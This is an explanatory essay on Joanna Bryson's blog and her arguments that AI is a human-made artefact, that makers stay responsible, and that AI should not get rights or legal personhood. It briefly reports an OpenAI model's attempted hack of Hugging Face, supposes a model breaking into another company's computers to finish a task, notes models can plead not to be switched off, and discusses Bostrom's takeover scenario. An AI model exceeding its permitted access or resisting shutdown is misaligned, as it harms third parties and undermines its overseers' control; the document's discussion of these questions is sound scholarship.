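# Adventures in NI, Joanna Bryson's blog on AI ethics and governance

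## The blog and its central claim that AI is an artefact

*Adventures in NI* is the blog of Joanna Bryson, Professor of Ethics and Technology at the Hertie School, a university in Berlin that specialises in governance. NI stands for natural intelligence, the intelligence of humans and other animals. Bryson has blogged about natural and artificial intelligence (AI) since 2007. Her posts on ethics and law start from the claim that an AI system is an artefact, something people make deliberately, and that people therefore remain responsible for what it does.

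The blog has never had a fixed form. Bryson recalls in *Adventures in NI*, a page about the blog on her website, that it began as open letters to her family and later became the place for ideas she would have liked to turn into a paper or newspaper article but never did. Some posts are a few paragraphs of argument, while others are anecdotes or notes for officials. *Human Experience and AI Regulation* (Bryson, 2024) is the rough preprint of a journal article, which she posted in January 2024 because the European Union was still arguing over its AI Act. She later added a line at the top that sends readers to the "much more lovely" final version. Bryson also adds to old posts. One from March 2015 now ends with an addendum about an article from October of that year, followed by links to posts from 2016 and 2017.

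The latest post that Bryson links from her list of publications is about the British cognitive scientist Margaret Boden and what it is like to be a woman in that field. It supplements Bryson's *Margaret Boden Obituary* (2025), published in *Nature* and dated 13 August on her site, so the post probably dates from the same summer.

Bryson came to AI from the study of animals. Her first degree, from the University of Chicago, was in behavioural science, and in Carnegie Council's *Is AI Just an Artifact?* (2024), a podcast interview, she recalls realising as a student that much of human intelligence is "sort of automatic". She then worked as a programmer for five years, took a master's degree in AI at Edinburgh and went to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where she worked on a humanoid robot called Cog. Her 2001 doctoral thesis, according to her curriculum vitae, dealt with modularity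 and coordination in complex artificial agents. She taught computer science at the University of Bath from 2002 and moved to the Hertie School in 2020. Her backgrounds in animal behaviour and AI both show in the blog. After years around monkeys, she is unlikely to think that intelligence makes a thing human, and she knows from programming robots that a robot's priorities can be a list that a colleague typed in.

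### Intelligence, moral agents and moral patients

In January 2019, after two civil servants had asked for a one-page briefing, Bryson wrote *A smart bureaucrat's guide to AI regulation*, which defines intelligence as "the capacity to do the right thing at the right time". More exactly, she counts computation as a physical process that takes time, memory and energy, and intelligence as the computation that turns perception, or information about the state of the world, into action. A bee that steers towards a flower has some intelligence and, on a generous reading, so does a thermostat that registers a cold room and switches on the boiler. The definition doesn't require consciousness, feeling or likeness to humans. Artificial intelligence is intelligence that somebody built on purpose.

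Bryson defines an agent as anything that changes its environment, as a chemical agent does. *Robots don't threaten, but may be useful threats*, a 2015 post for a Princeton blog, defines a moral agent as "something society holds responsible for the changes it effects". A moral patient, which many of the posts call a "moral subject", is a being to which others owe moral consideration. *The Limits of Artificial Agency* (Bryson, 2026), a set of lecture slides, describes moral patients as the responsibility of a society's agents.

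Intelligence in the modest sense implies neither status. The same slides give the example of parrots, which maintain large societies, care about social rank and take part in the moral life of the households that keep them, but will never take part in human law. A parrot is therefore intelligent and a moral patient, but nobody holds it legally responsible. A newborn baby is a moral patient long before it can do the right thing at the right time. A route planner turns traffic data into directions faster than any driver could, but nobody owes it anything, and people blame the company rather than the planner for a wrong turn.

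Under these definitions, a moral agent is whatever a society holds responsible, so a society that started to blame robots would make them moral agents. Bryson accepts this awkward consequence. She asks whether society *should* hold robots responsible, and says her own recommendations "cannot be certainly proved". The argument has to be about what follows from treating machines as responsible or not, and about who did what in making them.

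### The argument in four steps

The guide for bureaucrats contains the argument in a very compressed form. Spelled out, it runs as follows.

1. AI is intelligence that people build deliberately.
2. Building an artefact and operating it are both deliberate acts.
3. People answer for their deliberate acts.
4. Therefore people answer for AI.

Bryson adds the practical reason that some humans and their organisations would behave badly if they could shed this responsibility. Human justice works largely by dissuading wrongdoing, since not every wrong can be put right afterwards, and it can dissuade only humans.

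Companies build and run AI on purpose, but being responsible for an act does not necessarily make them responsible for everything that results from it. Having a child is often deliberate too, yet no court imprisons a mother for a robbery her grown son commits. If making a robot were like having a child, the maker's responsibility might be limited in the same way. Bryson therefore has to show that the two differ, which she tried to do in a March 2015 post titled "Robots are more like novels than children".

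### Novels, children and a Twitter bot

Bryson was responding to a talk by an anthropologist who used the verb "make" for both robots and children. She objected to the word because parents produce, feed and educate a child but do not author it. They cannot decide how many limbs it will have, whether it gets wings or wheels, or what kinds of light it can sense. Their will shapes the child a little, their culture more, and their evolutionary inheritance most of all. That inheritance also makes children like us, and is why they will share many of our feelings. A robot's makers are limited by physics and computation, but within those limits they can define everything. "We can perfectly determine a robot's goals and desires", Bryson writes, and even what it is capable of knowing. Making a robot is therefore closer to writing a novel or building a house. She had been making much the same argument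 in print since 1998, including in a 2010 chapter provocatively called "Robots should be slaves".

Bryson then applies the idea to the case of Jeffry van der Goot, whose Twitter bot produced posts at random, including one that read "I seriously want to kill people". A *Guardian* reporter told Bryson that van der Goot did not think he could be responsible for something the bot did randomly. "Completely wrong", Bryson replied. She held that he was responsible for making a threat, whether he typed the words himself or ran a program that produced them, but not for intending to kill, because he had no such intention. She also thought context mattered, because readers would take the sentence differently if it came from an obvious joke account.

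The verdict is persuasive, but it fits awkwardly with the rest of the post. Van der Goot did not determine that sentence at all, only that a program would put words together by chance and publish them under an account he had set up. Bryson holds him responsible on that basis alone. So even in 2015, her judgement about responsibility did not depend on whether the maker had chosen, or even foreseen, the particular output.

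The post also argues that humans trusting robots is different from robots trusting humans. On the same day, Bryson sat on a board that was trying to write an international standard for robot ethics. Its members wondered whether a single line on "trust" could cover both, and soon decided that it could not. Engineers should design robots to be trustworthy, and they need to worry about a robot that behaves inconsistently and loses trust it needs for its work. People are right to stop trusting a broken robot. But humans are sometimes unreliable by nature, and engineers cannot redesign them. A robot needs a model of how humans behave, rather than a bond of trust with its user, so that it can anticipate them and detect unexpected behaviour. Bryson says this asymmetry exists because humans fully author robots but do not author each other.

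She has since hardened this view. By 2018, Bryson was arguing in *AI & Global Governance*, under the heading "No One Should Trust AI", that people can and should engineer AI for accountability instead. In her 2026 slides, she explains that trust is a relationship between peers, in which one party leaves the other free to let them down, and that robots are not peers. She spoke of trustworthy robots in 2015 but has mostly stopped doing so, though her underlying idea about authorship has not changed.

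### Can makers determine what a trained model does?

For some machines, the claim about perfect control is almost literally true. In another post, Bryson describes a toy robot dog that does a flip, lands on its bottom, turns its eyes red and barks. The girl who owns it says it is angry. Bryson explains to her and her brother that the programmers decided how much memory to give the dog and could have made it remember the flip, but did not. They had programmed the anger too. The comparison with a novelist works very well here, because somebody decided every mood the dog has.

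Makers of current AI models work differently. The developer of a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, writes code for a network with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, and gathers an enormous amount of text. A training algorithm then changes the weights in very small steps to improve the network's predictions of the next piece of text. In further rounds of training, the developer rewards the answers it prefers. Nobody writes a line of code that definitively sets the model's goals, and nobody can tell from the weights everything the model will do, so the developer learns much of this by testing.

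Bryson knows all this and still holds that AI is an artefact. She writes in the 2026 slides that deep learning systems "are also engineered". People worked out the methods for training networks with many layers, built the chips and supplied the data. She explains that developers also use training to produce "guardrails", additional context that suppresses bad outputs the underlying model would otherwise retrieve. She regards a chatbot's false statement as a prediction from a part of the data that held too little information, not as a lie or a hallucination. On social media she has mocked a headline about AI acting "spontaneously", asking what the word could mean for "a designed, built, paid for artefact". The abstract of a September 2026 Max Planck Law talk, *How and Why Maintain Human Agency and Digital Sovereignty*, describes AI systems as expressing capital and existing human culture,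 "not personality".

These points justify the word "engineered" but not "perfectly determine". A developer who has to add guardrails to a model has not determined its behaviour in advance, and can only find out whether the guardrails work through further tests. In late 2026, developers were still encountering behaviour they had not intended. That November, AIhub (2026) brought together five AI researchers to discuss "rogue AI" after an OpenAI model's attempted hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. One of them, Tom Dietterich of Oregon State University, accepted the word "rogue" in some sense, but drew a comparison with ordinary software, citing programs that damage a file system before their users can stop them and old computer viruses that still circulate on the internet.

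Bryson has two ways to defend the 2015 sentence. She could say that "can" refers to an option. Nobody forces a company to build a system by training it on more text than any person could read, and a company that picks a method with unpredictable results has picked the unpredictability too, much as van der Goot did. Or she could retreat to a narrower claim, as she seems to have done in recent work. In *Do We Collaborate With What We Design?* (2025), Katie Evans, Scott Robbins and Bryson allow a machine considerable independence in how it reaches its ends, but hold that at least one human always chooses those ends. On this account, a model that broke into another company's computers to finish a task would have varied the means, but the end would still belong to whoever set the task. This claim is more plausible than perfect control, but it is less clear how it applies when training has left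 a model with a tendency that nobody asked for and that serves no end anyone chose.

### The responsibility gap

The empirical claim that makers control what AI does is distinct from the normative claim that they are responsible for what it does. The empirical claim, in the strong form Bryson gave it in 2015, is false for trained models. This leaves open whether the normative claim is false too.

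In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias gave the best-known argument that it does, in *The Responsibility Gap*. Matthias reasoned that we can fairly hold a person responsible for an outcome only if that person knew enough about what would happen and had enough control to prevent it. A machine that learns as it operates changes its own rules of behaviour. After a while neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict what it will do, so neither can fairly be held responsible, and the machine can't be blamed either. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines or face a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot close. This worry applies to a great deal of technology because, as *Recommendations for Future Development of Artificial Agents* points out, people deploy artificial agents to perform tasks on their behalf, many of which involve learning and decision-making.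 In a doctoral thesis, Porter (2021) traces the problem to unforeseen harms, which challenge the common-sense view that some human is morally responsible.

A reader raised a version of this objection in the comments under Bryson's Princeton post, arguing that humans had never been in charge of the process that produced them, and that a machine which forms goals from its own experience would simply continue that process. Bryson agreed that people have never fully understood or controlled their own intelligence and culture, but she denied that ignorance removes responsibility. She replied that people and organisations always have to act, and that even a deliberate failure to intervene is an act. For her, the important difference was between things that evolved, mostly with nobody watching, and things that people build within a society that already has words like "just" and "ought".

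Ordinary practice gives Bryson considerable support. The keeper of a tiger is responsible if it escapes, and an employer often pays for a clerk's mistake, although nobody authored the tiger or the clerk. A German court recently held Google liable for errors in the AI summaries it places above search results. *AI and Liability* (Willison, 2026) quotes the security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders on the ruling. They argue that a company that hired human writers for the same job would be liable for their inaccuracies, and that using AI should not excuse it. Responsibility in these cases does not require control over the particular outcome. However, the cases also suggest that Bryson's conclusion depends less on authorship than the comparison with novels implies. The tiger's keeper is responsible for having decided to keep a tiger, and the corresponding decision for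 a company is to release a model and continue running it.

Her fuller reply to the gap is a standard of conduct. In the guide for bureaucrats, accountability means that the producers of an AI system can demonstrate due diligence, the care one can reasonably expect of them, and can show, chiefly from their records, that their procedures match the state of the art. This does not require anyone to understand every weight in the network. Bryson compares it to auditing a bank, where auditors examine the accounts rather than the synapses in the bankers' brains. Matthias asks whether the manufacturer could have predicted a particular action, whereas Bryson asks whether it chose its data sensibly, tested before release, kept testing afterwards and acted on what it found. A maker can control all of that even when it cannot control the output. Large language models also do most of their learning before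 release, so their developers have a largely finished product to examine, which Matthias's manufacturer did not.

It does not close the gap completely. A developer could take every reasonable precaution and the model might still injure someone in a way that no test would have revealed. By the standard of due diligence, the developer would not be at fault. The law could still make it pay compensation, as it sometimes does with manufacturers who are not at fault, but Matthias and Porter are asking about blame, and a developer can owe compensation without deserving blame. This would probably not trouble Bryson much, since she wants to keep makers careful, and no amount of care would have prevented an injury that nobody could have foreseen.

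The phrase "state of the art" is a harder problem for Bryson. It is a demanding standard in a mature industry, but if the best available methods still produce models that do things nobody intended, a company could follow all of them and release a system it cannot reliably control. Bryson could reply that release is itself a deliberate act, and that a diligent company would keep such a system off the market. That would follow from her four steps, but it is a much stricter rule than following current procedures, and the 2019 guide does not state it.

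## Why Bryson opposes rights and legal personhood for AI

Bryson opposes making AI systems legal persons, which can hold rights and duties in their own name, because makers could then hand their responsibility for AI to the AI itself. She also opposes building AI that would deserve moral rights. These objections are separate because a legal person need not be a moral patient. A company, for example, can own land and sue its neighbours even though it has no feelings.

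### What "Robots should be slaves" meant

*Robots Should Be Slaves* (Bryson, 2010) claims that having servants is useful, provided that it dehumanises nobody, that a robot can be a servant without being a person, that it is right for people to own robots, and that it would be wrong to let them think their robots are persons. By "slaves" Bryson meant "servants you own", and expressly not "people you own".

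Much of the chapter is about what humans lose when they treat machines as persons. People have limited time for relationships, and a robot can take up hours they would have spent with friends or family. Treating machines as persons also gives organisations an excuse for poor service. Bryson describes an unstaffed railway station where a train fails to make its scheduled stop at six on a Sunday morning. The ticket machines may offer more languages than a clerk could, but nobody is there to apologise or find passengers a taxi to the airport. She holds robot builders responsible for preventing such confusion. She says they should back up a robot's memory continuously, mass-produce its body and avoid a human shape where they can, so that nobody would hesitate between saving a person and saving a robot from a burning building.

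On the podcast *Imaginary Worlds*, Bryson explains that earlier papers making the same case had gone almost unnoticed, and that she chose the title hoping to be "third time lucky". The title attracted readers, but many thought she meant that robots could be human and that people should treat them badly anyway.

By October 2015 Bryson had dropped the line from her talks. In a blog post titled "Clones should not be slaves", she explains that she had taken it for granted that humans cannot be slaves, and had expected the word "slave" to stress that robots are not human. She came to see that nobody can use the word without invoking its human history. In a February 2021 update she admits that the metaphor may "now seem insane", but points out that electrical engineers had long called devices "master" and "slave" and were only then reconsidering the terms. This may explain why the word came easily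 to her, but it is a weak defence, because the 2010 chapter discusses the African slave trade and does not mention circuits.

The argument survives without the word. Bryson restated it in a March 2016 update to the same post, after a long discussion on Twitter:

1. People will own whatever they manufacture.
2. It is wrong to own a moral patient.
3. Therefore people should not manufacture moral patients.

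She adds that builders can follow this rule, because intelligence alone does not make something a moral patient. The argument leaves open whether a robot could ever deserve rights. Her conclusion is the title of a January 2017 post, "If robots ever need rights we'll have designed them unjustly".

### Manufactured beings that nobody may own

Bryson wrote the clones post in reply to a question about *R.U.R.*, the 1920 Czech play that introduced the word "robot". The play's robots, like the replicants in the film *Blade Runner*, are living beings that a company manufactures for work. Bryson calls them modified clones and writes that "Clones should NOT be slaves". She argues that they would inherit apes' trouble with subordination, so owning them would be wrong and would damage them permanently.

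Bryson counts replicants as moral patients even though they are artefacts by her own definition. Being an artefact therefore doesn't rule out moral status, which depends on the traits the makers put in or allow. In a 2022 radio interview, Philosophy Talk's *Could Robots Be Persons?*, she said that cloning a human was probably the only technical way to make something with an ape's motivations, and that a cloned human would deserve the same rights as anyone else.

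Large language models are harder to place because, although they have no ape ancestry, they learn from text by people who do. A model can therefore plead convincingly not to be switched off. Bryson has an answer in *How do we hold AI itself accountable?* (2018), where she remarks that anyone can easily write a program that says "Don't put me in jail!" Such words are poor evidence that a program minds what happens to it, but they don't show that it doesn't, and nobody can settle the question for a trained model by reading its code.

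### Moral status as a choice

Bryson (2016), in *Patiency Is Not a Virtue*, gave the argument a more theoretical basis, and a journal published a version in 2018. Patiency is the condition of being a moral patient. Bryson does not ask whether robots could have it. Human cultures already extend it to some books and flags, so they could extend it to robots as well. She asks whether they should, and who would benefit. She assumes two axioms:

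1. A moral system should be coherent, on the same principle that laws nobody can enforce are not useful.
2. Where possible, it should restructure existing norms as little as it can, because new norms may cause social disruption or long-term instability.

A society can decide both how to design an artefact and how to treat it, whereas it can decide only how to treat an animal or another human, because they already exist. It therefore has to decide what kind of AI to build at the same time as it decides what moral status to give it.

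Bryson then weighs the benefits and harms of giving AI moral status. People might enjoy having created something they owe duties to, and in the long term moral status might be a simpler way to control very complex intelligence. But customers could spend money on a robot when their children or parents need that money, and citizens could blame a robot for deaths in war that were a politician's fault. The AI would lose nothing by not having moral status, provided its builders never made it long for status or fear injury. It could have a complaint only if there were "rights of the 'unbuilt'". She concludes that people are obliged not to build AI they would have obligations to, though she concedes that this last step is debatable.

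The second axiom, a preference for existing norms, is a reasonable guide to what people should build, because nobody has to build a robot with moral claims. It would be a bad guide to the treatment of a moral patient that somebody had already built. The same preference would have counted against abolishing slavery or giving women the vote, when the norms ignored the claims of people who already existed.

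### Owning, serving and the slave metaphor

Josh Landy, one of the *Philosophy Talk* hosts, challenged the premise about ownership by asking why people couldn't make a person-like robot and treat it as a friend without owning it. Bryson replied that AI is a product and has to be safe, so its makers must test it and know what it is doing. She also feared that artificial friends would mostly "insert corporate extensions into our households". That is a plausible prediction about companies, but it doesn't make ownership unavoidable. What people can own depends on the law, and a legislature could make an exception for some machines.

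The premise that owning a moral patient is wrong is too broad. People own dogs and parrots, which Bryson counts as moral patients, and she does not ask anyone to free them. The clones post suggests a narrower premise, that it is wrong to own a being that ownership itself would harm, such as a human or a replicant.

A company could get around this version by designing a being that has moral status but enjoys serving. In *Against Willing Servitude* (2025), the philosopher Adam Bales argues that doing so would violate the being's autonomy. If parents could choose genes that made their daughter love doing their housework, her contentment would hardly excuse them. Bryson comes close to describing the design Bales objects to when she writes that makers can safely eliminate the "dysphoric aspect of subservience". She could reply that her robots have no moral status, and so no autonomy to violate.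 That reply works if only a being that can suffer has moral status. But if having aims of one's own is enough, makers could wrong a robot even if they had designed it never to mind anything.

David Gunkel, a philosopher of technology, has been Bryson's most persistent critic. Gunkel, Bryson and Torrance write in the proceedings of a 2012 symposium that the connection between the two began in a cheap apartment building on Chicago's north side, two decades before they took opposite sides in this debate. Gunkel complains that writers on care robots consider the rights and welfare of human patients but not those of the robots. He also objects that slavery corrupts masters whether or not the slaves are human. Gregory Hampton, who teaches literature at Howard University, made a similar point on *Imaginary Worlds*. He recalled that defenders of American slavery also said their slaves were not human,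 and argued that treating a thing like a slave affects the owner even if the thing never becomes conscious.

Bryson answers the first complaint by saying that Gunkel has overlooked her concern for AI well-being, since she wants builders not to give AI any capacity for humiliation or fear. She takes the worry about owners more seriously. The best argument she knows against her position is that mistreating something that resembles a human might lead people to treat humans and animals worse. She wants builders to prevent this by making robots that people won't mistake for beings that deserve empathy, and by making clear how they work. But companies have strong commercial reasons to do the opposite. In *Should AIs be people too?*, an essay for the Future of Life Institute, Brakel (2026) describes a "Save 4o" campaign by users who thought OpenAI was cruel to replace an older model. More than a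 hundred people attended a funeral for one of Anthropic's models.

Abeba Birhane and Jelle van Dijk also reject robot rights, but they object to Bryson's metaphor of robots as slaves. In 2020 they argued that robots are not the kind of thing that can be granted rights, and that the debate distracts from harm to people, including biased systems and the exploitation of workers. They share Bryson's concern with human oppression, but they find the word "slave" misleading even for a machine that feels nothing, because a slave is someone who could have rights but is denied them by others. Calling a robot a slave therefore implies that it, too, could have rights.

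### Building a moral patient by accident

Bryson's rule is useful only if builders can tell when they are about to break it. In 2016 she was confident that they could avoid building AI that suffers, because they had already built machines that played chess better than any human and did not suffer. She knew of the theory that strong AI might need pain and social striving, as animals do, but saw no evidence for it. If somebody demonstrated the theory, she wrote, society should stop, seek advice, and work out laws and norms before deciding how much moral agency to permit.

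However, there is no accepted test for when that moment has come. In Asterisk's *Are AIs People?*, the AI welfare researcher Rob Long, when pressed for a number, put the odds that the best current systems are moral patients at 5%, rising to 40% by 2030. These are guesses, but if they are even roughly right, companies may already be running the risk that Bryson wants them to avoid, even though no one chose to build a moral patient.

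Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has responded with precautions. In April 2025 it announced a research programme on model welfare. That August it let two of its models end persistently abusive conversations, and in November it promised to preserve the weights of every publicly released model for as long as the company exists. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) notes that Anthropic describes its model's moral status as "deeply uncertain".

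The 2010 chapter contains a reply to precautions of this kind. The philosopher Daniel Dennett had argued in 1987 for erring on the side of caution, because dismissing a sentient being would be a terrible mistake. Bryson answered that generosity also takes human time and money and can weaken human responsibility. But these burdens vary greatly from one precaution to another. Storing weights costs little and relieves nobody of blame, and it resembles the continuous backup that Bryson demanded of robot builders. Her reply is much stronger against giving an AI system property or the right to sue.

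### Electronic persons and shell companies

In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider giving the most sophisticated robots legal status as "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause". Bryson recalled in her radio interview that transhumanists and carmakers liked the idea. Transhumanists hoped for beings superior to humans, or for humans uploaded into computers. Carmakers wanted to limit their liability for self-driving cars because they had to compete with Google and Apple.

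Bryson wrote a reply later that year with two law professors, Mihailis Diamantis and Tom Grant. They accepted that a legal system can make almost anything a legal person, and asked what purpose doing so would serve. In a longer 2018 paper with the same title as her post, Bryson argues that a legal person must be able to know the law and act on it, and that the law's penalties must dissuade it. Companies qualify as long as the humans who control them suffer when the company does wrong. Some countries also recognise religious idols as legal persons, though idols need protection rather than punishment. Believers suffer greatly if someone damages an idol, and nobody can replace it. A robot might be irreplaceable too, but only because its makers chose not to use backups and standard parts.

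The condition about penalties is harder for AI to meet. Bryson argues that jail and disgrace deter humans because humans have a deep aversion to isolation and loss of status. Other social animals share this aversion, and even a guppy can die of stress when it is cut off from its group. An engineer could add something similar to a machine, but it would not deter the machine the way the aversion deters humans. Bryson imagines giving a robot or a smartphone a timer and a bomb that explodes if the device is alone for five minutes. Isolation would then be far more destructive to the phone than it is to a human, but the phone's alarm clock and address book would still have no aversion to it.

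In the July 2018 post, Bryson says that nobody can program the human aversion into a device. By September she says only that nobody can do it "easily", and asks what right anyone would have to make something that can suffer and then sell it. The later argument is better because it connects the legal objection to the moral one. To make AI punishable in the way humans are, a company would have to build something that can suffer, which Bryson says nobody should do.

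Bryson calls an AI person with no humans behind it "the ultimate shell company", because a firm could use one to avoid liability for harm. Suppose a delivery firm's driverless van hits a cyclist, and a court awards the cyclist €2 million. Today the firm or its insurer would have to pay, which gives the firm a reason to buy better sensors. If the law recognised AI persons, the firm could register its driving system as one, give it €50,000, lease it the vans and take nearly all its income in fees. After the same accident, the court would order the AI person to pay, and it would hand over its €50,000 and go bankrupt. The firm would keep the vans and the fees, and could register another copy of the software. The cyclist would be left with most of the loss, and the people who chose the cheap sensors would lose almost nothing.

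Firms can already try this with an underfunded subsidiary. But a subsidiary usually has human directors whom a prosecutor can charge, and courts sometimes hold a company's owners responsible. They don't always do so. The International Tin Council, which a group of states had set up, ran out of money in the 1980s and left large debts. In 1989 the House of Lords ruled that its creditors could not recover them from the member states. Bryson, Diamantis and Grant treat the case as a warning about new kinds of legal person. The Commission soon dismissed the Parliament's idea, which relieved Bryson, who had pictured "bazillions of new shell companies on wheels".

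### Argentina's AI companies and the American bans

The idea came up again in May 2026, when Argentina's government sent Congress a bill to create "non-human corporations". AI agents could run these companies, sign contracts and hold assets, with no human shareholders. President Javier Milei defended the plan in a communiqué from the Presidencia de la Nación, *Legal personhood for AI companies* (2026). He argued that a company with its own assets gives victims something to claim against. He also wrote that if bankruptcy is like death for an AI, the AI would probably take fewer risks than a human executive, who at worst faces prison.

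AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) makes a more careful version of the deterrence argument. An AI agent with goals needs money and computing power to pursue them, so a court could influence it by threatening to take them away, even if the agent felt nothing. Bryson's smartphone example doesn't answer this argument, because a phone's address book cannot respond to a threat, while an agent planning a long task can take a possible fine into account. Bryson, Diamantis and Grant had been less absolute in 2017, when they accepted that very careful planning might make it possible to hold robots to their obligations.

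A bigger problem for Milei's argument is that programs can be copied. Bankruptcy resembles death only if the same program cannot start again under another name. Bryson (2026) warns in *Legal personality for artefacts breaks justice and democracy* that anything people can manufacture and replicate quickly would become "just a vector of power for capital" if it were given responsibility. The largest models are harder to replicate, but she regards those as corporate infrastructure. A legislature could require a large deposit or insurance before registering an AI person, which would help the cyclist. But humans would have to provide the money, so they would again be the ones deterred.

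Argentina's bill goes some way in that direction. According to The Next Web's *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans* (2026), even the most autonomous type of company would need a human legal representative and a human promoter with unlimited liability for its obligations at formation. These requirements offer more protection than a pure AI person would, but the promoter's liability at formation may be of little use to someone the company injures years later.

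By September 2026, the American states of Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee had banned legal personhood for AI, and legislators had introduced similar bills in 12 states since 2022, AI Frontiers reports. *Utah HB 249* prohibits governmental entities from granting or recognising legal personhood in AI, land, bodies of water or astronomical objects. Oklahoma's House of Representatives passed a bill to prohibit AI personhood by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026. Its sponsor gave nearly the same reason as Bryson in Kiowa County Press' *Oklahoma lawmaker proposes bill to prohibit AI from reaching personhood status*, saying that companies should not be able to shift the blame for a self-driving car crash onto the AI.

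Missouri's proposed "AI Non-Sentience and Responsibility Act" would go further. According to the Missouri House of Representatives' official summary, *HB 1746* would declare every AI system non-sentient for all purposes of state law. Although a legislature can decide who pays for a crash, it cannot settle by vote whether a machine feels anything. Bryson's case does not need such a declaration, since she thinks people can remain agnostic about whether AI has experiences as long as builders leave out suffering.

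According to AI Frontiers, the new bans also don't address whether non-persons may run a corporation. The legal scholar Shawn Bayern has described how someone could set up two limited liability companies, put an AI system in charge of each, make each company a member of the other and then withdraw. The AI systems would then run companies that are legal persons without needing to be legal persons themselves. To keep a human answerable, as Bryson wants, a state would have to require every company to have one, whether or not the state had banned AI personhood.

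## Why Bryson doubts an AI takeover, and which dangers she stresses

Bryson wants a human to answer for every AI system partly because she thinks the danger comes from humans. People who warn that AI could destroy humanity may mean that AI systems will turn against humans on their own, or that humans will use AI to do catastrophic harm. Bryson rejects the prediction of a takeover but takes misuse very seriously. In a 2017 talk, she argued that AI's main threat was that people would use it to predict and manipulate behaviour, not anything AI itself would do to people.

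Two years earlier, Bryson (2015) had told *The Observer* that it was wrong to think of AI as alien, because it "just makes us smarter". She said that as humanity gets smarter, it keeps creating dangers such as climate change and nuclear weapons, so the question is whether it can keep regulating itself, including its use of AI. She thought humanity was doing "pretty well" so far, but said nobody could guarantee there would be no mistakes.

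### Fear of robots as mistaken identity

In *Just an Artifact*, a 2011 update of Bryson's first paper on robot ethics, Bryson and Kime try to explain why even some computer scientists expect machines to conquer the world. They start with ethics, which they think evolved because it holds societies together. No society can afford enough police to watch everyone, so most people have to behave well of their own accord. They do so largely because they identify with others. They care most about their families, then about neighbours and others they have something in common with.

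Bryson and Kime think people extend this identification to machines because they have the wrong idea of what makes them human. The creatures most like humans are other animals, so humans have defined themselves by what animals lack, chiefly language, mathematics and reason. A machine that can talk or calculate then seems human, and people assume it must want power as they do. But Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion, played superbly without the feeling of power that may drive a human player. Its program had no representation of power or human society, unless one counts the values it gave to the pieces.

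On this view, AI's dangers are the same in kind as those of factories, advertising, weapons and political systems. The people who control any of these may misuse it, through carelessness or malice. Such dangers can still be large, since societies accept many road deaths for the convenience of cars. But because they are the same in kind, familiar precautions such as auditing should work. Bryson and Kime give the example of credit card companies, whose software looks for signs that a thief is using a card. The software may block the card, but an employee then phones the customer to check.

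The diagnosis may well be right about many people who fear robots, but that would not make them wrong, because people can reach a true belief for bad reasons. The paper's argument is also weakened by its own example of a worm, a self-copying program that spread across the early internet in 1988. Bryson and Kime point out that worms can disable computers around the world by monopolising their processors, and that a worm no more intends this than a bomb intends to destroy a city. If a program can take over computers without wanting anything, Deep Blue's lack of ambition gives little reason to rule out an AI takeover.

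In her 2015 post for Princeton's *Freedom to Tinker* blog, Bryson writes that "people use robots to kill or replace each other". She dislikes the phrase "killer robots" because taxpayers who believe in sentient enemies may overlook the people and organisations that chose to use the machines. In 2011 she and Kime had predicted that experience with robots would end this confusion among the public. By 2015 she was "increasingly doubting" this, and thought that emotional engagement with anything humanoid might be inevitable. People later attended a funeral for an AI model despite presumably having plenty of experience with chatbots, which suggests that her doubt was justified.

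She had nevertheless signed an open letter against autonomous weapons, which newspapers called the "killer robot" letter, because its text was clear about the danger of taking humans out of decisions to kill. She even conceded that Terminator pictures might do some good if they made more people think about income inequality and the future of work.

### Humans as the intelligence explosion

The classic takeover scenario involves an "intelligence explosion", an idea that the mathematician I. J. Good described in 1965 and the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed in 2014. In this scenario, a machine that can improve its own intelligence does so faster and faster, then causes terrible side effects while pursuing a goal humans gave it. In Bostrom's best-known example, an AI with the goal of making paperclips turns the whole planet into them.

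In her 2026 slides, Bryson argues that the intelligence explosion has already happened and "is us". If intelligence consists of parts such as perception, action and memory, then writing and every machine count as AI, and humans have been enhancing themselves with it for 12,000 years. She concludes that "We're the Paperclips", because humans have turned fossil fuels and existing life into more biomass but fewer species.

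This is a good reason to worry about damage already under way, but using it as a reply to Bostrom concedes a great deal. Humans wiped out other species without malice, because they had other goals and the species in their way were not clever enough to stop them. Bostrom fears that an AI system could treat humans the same way.

In the slides, Bryson stresses political dangers. Companies often use AI to obscure who is accountable, and she thinks that mystifying it may contribute to inequality, which can destabilise governments and leave them less able to deal with environmental crises. She has researched part of this chain. In a 2020 paper, she, Stewart and McCarty proposed an explanation for why political polarisation grows when inequality rises and the economy declines. Her unpublished work on Dutch survey data suggests that people become more hostile to other parties after they fall into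 economic insecurity. The link between AI and inequality is weaker. In 2015 she thought it quite possible that culture and politics, rather than information technology, had kept wages flat since 1978.

In *Full response to the April 2026 UN Consultation*, Bryson (2026) says her greatest concern is "the false narrative that [AI] can replace humans", together with the devaluation of human lives by regimes that cut spending on health and education or exclude and kill whole populations. She also asks the United Nations for "no nonsense about how AI itself is an existential threat", meaning a threat to humanity's survival or long-term prospects.

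### What AI has in common with nuclear technology

Bryson's own favourite comparison for AI is nonetheless with a technology that could end civilisation. In the April 2021 post "Two ways AI technology is like nuclear technology", Bryson addresses people who think that "AI 4 Good" projects can solve the problems of regulation. She gives two reasons why they can't:

1. Good applications do not cancel out bad ones. Even if nuclear power were perfectly clean and safe, the world would still have to regulate nuclear weapons and try to avoid nuclear war.
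2. Good applications also have hazardous by-products. Nuclear power leaves waste, and useful AI leaves someone able to identify who will vote for whom, who might found an opposition party and who might blow the whistle on an employer.

Bryson admits that many regimes jailed or killed their opponents without help from AI. She updated the post as readers responded. On 28 April 2021, after an argument with supporters of nuclear power, she wrote that solar and wind power were now extremely cheap and their equipment about 95% reusable. The next day she acknowledged that Luke Stark had made a similar point in 2019, when he called facial recognition "the plutonium of AI". In October 2023 she linked to a new article on the subject she had written with David Backovsky of the Hertie School's Centre for International Security.

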